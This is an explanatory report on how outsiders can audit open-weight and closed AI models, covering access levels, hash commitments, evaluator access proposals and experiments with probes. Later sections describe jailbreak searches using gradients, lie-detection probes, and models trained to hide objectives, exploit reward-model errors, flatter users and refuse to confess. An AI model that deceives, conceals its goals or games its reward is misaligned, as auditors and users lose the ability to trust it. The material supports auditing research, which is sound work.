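# Technical methods for transparency over open-weight and closed AI models

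## What open and closed releases leave hidden

AI transparency is the extent to which people outside a company can find out what its AI models do, how the company made them and how it uses them. Those who want to know include customers, researchers, regulators, and the writers and artists whose work was used in training. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and calculate which words are likely to come next. People call a model closed when its developer keeps it on its own machines and lets customers use it over the internet. They tend to call it open when the developer puts its files online for anyone to download, although most of these releases are less open than the word implies.

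### The parts of a model

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers of arithmetic there are and how each passes its results to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers and a smaller one. The larger model uses about 49 billion of those weights to process each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

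Training produces the weights. The training code feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens of training data, saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Further training on worked examples and ratings then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

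Customers rarely use a model's weights alone. The company running the model puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text and adds safeguards such as filters that block certain requests or answers. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the model was trained to refuse certain requests. Serving software loads the weights onto chips, picks each next token from the model's probabilities, and often stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation).

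In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as the whole system that takes in text, processes it through a hidden procedure that may involve several models and other components, and outputs text. For an open-weight model, they require the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. A fully open release adds the training data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints.

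| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Architecture | Hidden or partly described | Public | Public |
| Training data | Broad summary at most | Usually a broad summary | Downloadable, or anyone can rebuild them |
| Training code | Hidden | Usually hidden | Public |
| Checkpoints | Hidden | Usually only finished models | Many, from different stages |
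| System prompt | Usually hidden | User's own choice on the user's machine; often hidden in a hosted product | Same as open-weight |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Visible only through their effects | Optional on the user's machine; often hidden in a hosted product | Same as open-weight |
| Serving software | Hidden | Public code for running the model; a host's own set-up stays hidden | Same as open-weight |

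Most models described as open source belong in the middle column because their developers withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. DeepSeek's report, for example, gives the learning rates, batch sizes and settings of the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights. But it describes the corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in a paragraph or two, naming mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories".

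The AI definition from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires "sufficiently detailed data information" but not the training data themselves. This compromise remains contested, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the definition requires.

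Publishing weights is also a poor predictor of how much else a company will publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the transparency of thirteen companies on a 100-point scale. Among the companies with open-weight flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall mean of about 41. Writer, a company whose model is closed, finished in the top three. Only IBM released code that lets others train its model as well as run it.

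Apertus, a family of models from a group of Swiss public institutions, gives an idea of what the right-hand column requires. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, checkpoints from each stage of later training, the data pipelines, the training code, the evaluation tools, and an inventory of the training datasets with versions and licences. *SwaFlow* (2026), a smaller research suite, includes 386 saved training states and the exact order in which the model saw its data. Anyone can restart training from any of those states or regenerate the data used in a given step. But releases like these are rare. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability, and the most capable models are closed, so outsiders know most about the models that probably worry them least.

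### What outsiders want to know

Published weights are most useful for finding out what a model can do. A tester can run a fixed copy as often as necessary and read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater instead, and the tester checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" as the filling than to "water". Someone who sees only the model's top answer cannot make this comparison. A tester with the weights can also retrain the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, which matters because anyone who downloads it can do the same. Through a chat window, a success shows that the system managed the task once, but a failure is weaker evidence because a filter or a hidden instruction may have caused it.

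Even with access to a model's weights, a high test score can be hard to interpret, because it may reflect memorization if the test questions were in the training data. None of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues assessed disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Experiments on downloaded models recover some traces of how the developer trained them, but a file of weights contains no readable record of training. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have described work on removing some harmful content before training. The public does not know the details of their methods or how well they work. All three companies have released open-weight models, so developers that release weights can also leave this information undisclosed.

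People who download a model's weights know what is on their own computer, but they can't assume that a website offering the same model runs it unchanged. The host may have quantised the weights or added a prompt. The problem is worse with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Nobody can now repeat that comparison for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions.

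Weights don't show how the company that made a model uses it internally. Companies use many models internally before customers see them, and an outsider might reasonably ask what work the models do there, who supervises it, and whether staff are using a stronger version that the company has not announced. The evidence is in logs, internal documents and what employees remember.

Finally, outsiders want to know whether the developer's statements are true. They can rerun a published benchmark if the developer releases the weights, prompts and settings, but they cannot check the developer's promises this way. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, observes that when companies do have safety frameworks, outsiders cannot verify that the companies follow them or that the frameworks work.

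A closed developer could in principle answer all of these questions privately, because it has the weights, data, logs and staff, though some answers aren't known to anyone yet. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, suggests that companies report so little about their models' effects on society partly because they have no good way to measure them. A closed developer can give an assessor as much access as it likes, from black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) to the weights and the related files and staff. An open-weight developer can give an assessor the same private access to whatever it has withheld. Because developers can release some parts and withhold others, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, want to drop the single scale from closed to open. They treat data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure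 as separate components, each of which a developer can open or close to a different degree.

### Who receives the information

Developers withhold information for reasons of varying merit, and companies usually cite trade secrets first. xAI challenged in court a California law that requires a summary of training data, arguing that the law forces it to give away secrets and compels its speech. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. Orr also notes that copyright lawsuits give companies a less respectable reason to stay vague about what they copied.

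Privacy is a better reason to withhold information, since logs of conversations, and training data drawn from them, can contain users' personal details. Security is another good reason, because a thief could steal the weights from any outsider who holds a copy and then remove the model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current defences against such tampering. Findings can also be hazardous to publish, since a full account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack would help someone planning a real one.

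But people who are affected by a model and had no part in making it need enough information to object, sue, choose another product or ask for a law. Orr argues that a list of datasets would not be enough, because it leaves out the developer's reasons for choosing them, and people can't contest those reasons without seeing them.

The spread of scores in the index of Wan and colleagues suggests that the companies' reasons justify less secrecy than the companies practise. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's example is limited, however, because its Granite 3 8B model cost about 10 million dollars in total by IBM's own account, and a company with a far more expensive model has more to lose to imitators. The disclosures about security are stronger evidence. Eight of the thirteen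 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to disclose other information.

Much of the conflict also depends on who receives the information. Anyone can check what a developer publishes without having to trust someone else's account, but competitors and attackers get it too, and no one can recall a weight file once people have downloaded it. A regulator can receive the same material in confidence and may have the power to demand more and to punish false statements, but the public sees only what the regulator releases. A vetted auditor, an outside specialist approved by the developer or a government, can examine the technical material in more depth than the public or a regulator can, but usually on terms the company has agreed to. The auditor may be unable to insist on a missing file or to publish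 an unwelcome result.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, already drew these distinctions in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It wanted government or independent audits of certain closed models, separate access for independent researchers, and public test results "to the extent possible". The agency was interested in closed models partly because their abilities indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later.

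### Hashes and commitments

When an auditor examines a model in confidence and reports that it passed, it can be hard to verify which model was examined. Bucknall asks how evaluators can confirm that they have the model they think they have. The public has the same worry, but sees only the auditor's report. Ordinary cryptography can solve part of this problem.

A hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit value, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value. Finding two different files with the same value by brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

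A toy model with a single parameter could be stored in a file that contains only the character 1. The SHA-256 hash of that file begins 6b86b273. If the parameter changes to 2, the hash begins d4735e3a, which has no visible relation to the old one. Likewise, changing the last digit of one parameter in a trillion-parameter file changes the hash of the whole file.

This lets a developer commit to a model without revealing it. On the day of release, the developer computes $h = H(W)$ from its weight file $W$ and publishes $h$. Later it privately gives an auditor a file $W'$, and the auditor computes $H(W')$. If this equals $h$, the auditor has the file the developer committed to, not a better-behaved one swapped in since. Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model, so a user can check that a download is identical to the file a testing laboratory examined.

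If a file is small, such as a short system prompt, an outsider could guess its contents, hash the guess and compare the result with the published hash. To prevent this, the developer joins a long random number $r$ to the file $m$ before hashing, publishes $H(r \,\|\, m)$, and hands over both $r$ and the file when opening the commitment.

Quantising the weights or saving them in another format changes the weight file's hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. The hash also covers only the weights, so a developer that wants to keep its system prompt and filters fixed has to commit to those too.

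Publishing a hash of a model file commits the developer to that file, but it does not show that the model is safe or has been tested, because any file can be hashed. Customers of a closed model also cannot use the hash to check which model they are talking to, because they receive only the model's text, not the file.

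## Levels of access and how they are provided

A customer who types into a chat window and reads the reply has black-box access to the model. Outside auditors of closed models have mostly had the same kind of access, though they send many more queries and choose them better. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough. The paper takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing, where they describe how much of a program's workings the tester can see. It adds outside-the-box access for the material around the model, such as training data and internal documents.

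### What each kind of access permits

With black-box access, an auditor can run a fixed set of questions and score the answers, or write prompts by hand that try to make the model misbehave. A program can automate the search by repeatedly changing a prompt, sending it, and keeping the changes that produce a worse answer. The auditor can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open-weight models, so black-box auditors already rely on white-box access to other models.

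Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates between input and output. Probabilities make it easier to search automatically for prompts that get past the model's refusals. The model may refuse two versions of a prompt in identical words, but the auditor can see that the second version made a forbidden answer slightly more likely and continue the search from that version.

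White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, all its activations, and the gradients, which show how a small change to any one number would alter the result. The auditor can pick an answer the model should refuse to give, calculate which changes to the prompt would make that answer more likely, and repeat until the model gives it. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also change the activations directly (a latent-space attack). Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples, can show whether a suppressed ability comes back.

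White-box auditors can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, while a white-box auditor can train a small classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them, although a poor classifier could also miss information that is there. The auditor learns less if the classifier succeeds, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

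Outside-the-box access lets an auditor search the training data for copyrighted or abusive material, check who rated the model's answers during training, and avoid repeating tests the developer has already run. The weights don't provide this information, so an auditor of an open-weight model may still have to ask the developer for it.

Casper and colleagues raise other objections to black-box audits. The auditor cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. When auditors ask a language model to explain a decision, its explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the decision.

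Not everyone has agreed that auditors need more than input/output access. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would "always be better methods" than reading source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and source code is only one of the things they want auditors to see. Bucknall and Trager provide better evidence for the sceptical view in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that many evaluations needed little more than the ability to send a lot of queries, preferably with some fine-tuning. One interviewee was "fairly confident" that no method of interpreting a model's internals was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. That opinion dates from 2023, and it weakens the case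 for studying activations more than the case for gradient attacks or fine-tuning, which don't depend on understanding what the activations mean.

### How much a clean black-box test proves

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 queries and finds no failures. Let $p$ be the chance of failure on any one query. If the queries are independent, the chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The auditor can then look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

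$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, since the upper limit after $n$ clean queries is approximately $3/n$. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean queries, and someone or something would have to grade all the answers.

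The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a model receives a million queries a day, 1% of them are in a language the auditor left out, and the model fails on all of those. The test would find no failures, while the model would fail 10,000 times a day. Attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about attacks from the calculation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that ordinary use also changes after release, so a test set that resembled real use in March may not resemble it in September.

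Queries can also easily fail to be independent, because a thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions. The auditor has to query the same model throughout, which is hard to guarantee from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes providers switching to a quantised or weaker model without notice when their servers are busy, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. It also reports "crushingly low rate limits" on queries.

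Grey-box access can help auditors measure the probability of rare answers. If a model gives a particular forbidden answer to a particular prompt once in 10,000 tries, a black-box auditor needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who can obtain the probabilities of the tokens in that answer can multiply them to calculate the answer's probability without repeated sampling. But this works only for the exact wording the auditor checks, and a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

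### Three levels for outside evaluators

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

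| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) adds | AL3 (white-box) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, choice of how the system picks tokens, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, full access to the filters |
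| Training data | Excluded sources, hazardous topics included, subjects of later training | Nothing | Detailed contents, and how the company selected and cleaned them |
| Set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Short statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
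| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They match the levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

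AL1, the lowest level, is more access than many evaluators get. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The researchers had only public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. AL2 has more precedents. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

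A company can't fully make up for a lack of one kind of access with more of another. Token probabilities save some time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision. But a black-box evaluator may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even with the whole training set and months to look. Many internal test reports are also of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them.

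*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the names AL1 to AL3 but moves the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" therefore needs to say which paper's definition applies. Similarly, Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose their access and methods because readers can't judge a finding of no problems without knowing what the auditor was able to try.

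### Deeper access without the weights

A developer can let outsiders work with a model's internals without handing over its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a general approach in which the developer keeps the system on its own servers and people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Shevlane was mainly concerned with preventing misuse. Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to research and asked what an interface for researchers should offer.

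They first ask to know which model is answering, roughly how large it is, how the company fine-tuned it and what data went into it. They also want token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, and families of related models that differ in only one respect, such as size. Finally, they want old versions to stay available so that others can repeat an experiment. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends stable versions, and asks policymakers to set up an access programme with an independent mediator, so that the company doesn't decide alone who gets access.

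A research interface uses a lot of the developer's computing power, because old models and whole model families occupy chips that could be serving customers. It also needs stronger security than an ordinary interface, and somebody has to vet the applicants. Some of the information is commercially sensitive, and competitors can use even a model's size as a target. Bucknall and Trager therefore propose tiers, with the most sensitive access going to the most trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements that might prevent them from publishing some of their results. They left activations and weights out of their proposed interface because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

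#### Remote experiments

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that gives remote users access to activations. NNsight is a software package, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded American service that runs large models for researchers. The researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code, and NNsight turns it into a list of operations, noting where each one connects to the model's own calculation. The researcher sends this list to NDIF, whose servers carry out the operations while running the model and return only the values the researcher asked to save.

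In one example, the researcher prompts a version of Llama 3.1 with "The truth is the" and sets three of the numbers inside one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, which may change from "truth" to "lie". The experiment takes a few lines of code. It doesn't change the stored weights, so other people can use the same copy of the model at the same time.

Sharing matters because large models are expensive to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of chip memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of AI models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In their speed tests, experiments on models of about three billion parameters and up ran faster remotely than on a researcher's own dedicated machine. NDIF gives out free keys and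 hosts models including several from the Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

But all of these are open-weight models, so researchers already had permission for white-box access, and NDIF removes only the cost. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that developers of closed models could adopt the system, and encourage them to do so. Anthropic has built a similar system, Garçon, for its own staff, but each user needs a separate copy of the model.

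A closed developer would have more to protect than NDIF does. NDIF stops users from damaging the shared model, but users need to know the model's architecture to write an experiment. A closed developer would therefore have to reveal at least some of its model's architecture, as one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees warned. It would also have to restrict which values an experiment can return, because someone with enough activations can work out approximate weights. Casper and colleagues describe a possible arrangement, proposed by the non-profit OpenMined, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model with mock data and then submit them to run on the real ones. They call this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the auditor can run any white-box test but can't copy the weights.

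#### Versions without refusal training

A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be unable to, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. To find out which, an evaluator can query a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator needs only black-box access, so the developer doesn't have to reveal anything about the architecture.

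To provide a helpful-only version, the developer has to keep and serve an additional model, which is dangerous if misused. Charnock and colleagues mention that an evaluator might use it to plan a cyberattack. Results from this version give an idea of what a user could get after bypassing the product's refusals, but not of how often the product itself misbehaves.

#### Fine-tuning through an interface

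Fine-tuning can also take place on the developer's servers. The evaluator uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator queries the copy. OpenAI has sold a service like this for GPT-3.5. Evaluators need a version of the service without the usual checks on uploaded data, because they often want to train the model on material those checks would block.

Access to a model is most informative when users can also fine-tune it, either through a paid service or because the weights are public. For a closed model, the developer pays for the training and has to store the altered copies securely. It also has to protect the evaluator's examples, which would help an attacker if they leaked.

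### Leaks and safeguards

Developers object that this access could expose their models, and there is some evidence for this. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders can recover part of a production language model through its ordinary interface. Charnock and colleagues cite that work as a reason for caution about token probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Sharing the weights themselves is riskier still. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

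Ordinary customers can also extract a lot from a model. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models on OpenAI's outputs. A company that sells access to millions of strangers already accepts some leakage, and giving a few vetted auditors the same black-box access would add very little.

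Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, rated the risks of each kind of access after consulting 39 experts, including some from AI companies. They judged the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, to be the most dangerous overall. They gave reading the internals a high risk of theft and ordinary queries a medium risk. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of deeper access on the risk of theft as an open research question.

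One response to the objection is to limit the rate of queries, since copying a model through its interface takes a great many. But a good black-box test also takes many queries, so an auditor who needs three million to rule out a rare failure looks to the developer much like someone trying to copy the model. The developer can therefore give identified auditors a higher limit, log their activity and review odd patterns. Hurel and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, because intruders can use forgotten ones.

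For the most sensitive work, the auditor can use the developer's machines in a secure room, under an on-site agreement, and leave without a copy of anything. The developer has to provide the room and the staff to supervise it. Casper and colleagues compare the secure room to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Secure enclaves are designed to achieve a similar result with hardware.

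Legal terms can restrict how auditors use what they remember after an audit. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest, with penalties for breaking them. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could still carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. But the companies' own employees know much more, and competitors regularly try to hire them. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk.

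Even with better security, developers would have reasons to refuse access. A thorough audit might show that a model is worse than advertised or that the company managed its risks badly, which could damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers will have strong incentives to restrict auditors unless the law requires otherwise.

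## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Companies have reasons to restrict auditors, so it helps to know how much worse an audit gets when one kind of access is missing. Researchers can measure this on models with known faults, which they have usually planted themselves. They give auditors different amounts of access and compare which auditors find the fault.

### Trading access for data and computing power

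Auditors also need data and computing power, which the debate over access has mostly left out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more of one resource can make up for less of another.

The auditor in these experiments is a probe, a small neural network that uses information from the audited model to estimate something about it, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers train the probe on examples with known answers and test it on new ones, using many combinations of three resources: the level of access $\ell$, the number of queries $n$, and the number of parameters in the probe $p$, a proxy for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds token probabilities or a raw score. Each further level adds the activations from one more hidden layer (a layer between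 the input and the output), starting near the output.

For each combination, Goyal and colleagues record the best score $P(\ell, n, p)$ that any of their probes achieved. They then draw level curves through combinations with equal scores. If a curve passes through one point with little access and many queries and another with more access and few queries, an auditor could get the same score with less access by making more queries. If adding queries never moves the auditor to a higher-scoring curve, the extra queries are useless. The scores are lower bounds, because a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

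For fairness, looking inside the model barely helped. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which turns five numbers into a yes-or-no prediction. One of the numbers, $A$, records which of two groups a case belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions $f(x)$ for the two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

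A classifier that accepts 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15. More access reduced the average error in estimating the gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. It makes sense that more access helped less, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see but may have trouble getting enough of. If an auditor simply compares 50 answers for each group, the standard error of the estimated gap can be as high as 0.10, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

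Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In this experiment, with another 1,500 small classifiers, the auditor asked about one input and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different one. The probe had to tell honest responses from swapped ones. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

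When the probe received only yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Either answer could be right, so detecting a wrong one would require prior information about the model. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. These gains are averages that include tiny probes and auditors with a single query. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model and very little after that.

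The value of access here also depends on how well the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute inputs with less care, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A developer that could fabricate activations to match the original input would presumably be harder to catch.

### Detecting lies in language models

The remaining experiment is closer to the audits people want because it uses real language models, four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counts as a lie if the model, under instructions to deceive, gives the wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets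 right. In one such lie, Llama describes Bishkek as a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt, which would reveal whether the model had been told to deceive.

The table shows the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
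| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor's score is the chance that it rates a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. An auditor without access to hidden layers scores 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while one with access to a single hidden layer scores 0.92 with only 100. On average, then, access to the layer improves the score more than 2,900 extra transcripts do. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scores 0.98.

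Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe was given, which added about 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, so for this test grey-box access was almost as good as white-box access. Goyal and colleagues got these results after averaging the activations over the reply and compressing them from several thousand numbers to 256. A closed developer might be more willing to share 256 scrambled numbers per reply than its raw activations.

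The amount of data that access to a hidden layer can replace varies between models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98, compared with 0.88 for 3,000 transcripts without it. For Mistral, the larger set of transcripts gave the higher result, 0.88 compared with 0.85. A regulator that based its access requirements on tests of one model could easily ask for too much or too little on another.

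The comparison is probably also unfair to auditors who see only text. The probe received each message as a compressed count of its tokens, without their order, whereas a person could use an encyclopaedia to check that Bishkek isn't a cuisine. The larger sets of transcripts also mostly repeat the same three hundred or so statements, so 3,000 transcripts with more variety might have closed more of the gap.

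Goyal and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tried the same probes on other kinds of lie. In these transcripts, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picks a different answer from the one it normally gives, or misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones, which means that a probe rates a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply only two times in three. When Llama and Mistral picked a different answer from their usual one, the probes did no better than guessing.

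Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts of the same kind of lie lowered the average score on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 at every access level that included hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were learning details of the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who collected only one kind of lie would see scores on that kind of lie rise while the detector got worse at catching others. Auditors of a new model rarely know in advance which kinds to collect.

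### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe tests for one thing that the researcher has already chosen, but human auditors often have to work out what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether people could do this. In the game, one group trains a model with a hidden fault, and others try to find the fault without being told what it is.

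In one experiment, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Documents in its training data said that reward models overrate certain habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes or recommending films at the end of an answer. The model picked up these habits and learned to conceal the reason for them. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Goyal and colleagues contrast a successful team, which had the weights and the training data, with the team that failed, which could only query the model through an interface.

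One game with four teams can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, or either from the skill of the auditors. Researchers also can't rerun it with the same people once those people know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gets around this by giving the same game to an AI agent many times. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals were key to winning, and so was a search engine for its training data, which auditors of open-weight models usually lack. But Anthropic tested the agent on the same game it had used to develop it, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability.

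One black-box method worked to some extent on Anthropic's original model. When the auditor had the model continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of the samples contained information about the reward model's biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found a rate close to zero. They got better results with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can try to label. One feature activated whenever the model showed one of the trained habits. The researchers didn't run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

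Results from a larger set of models are less favourable to white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

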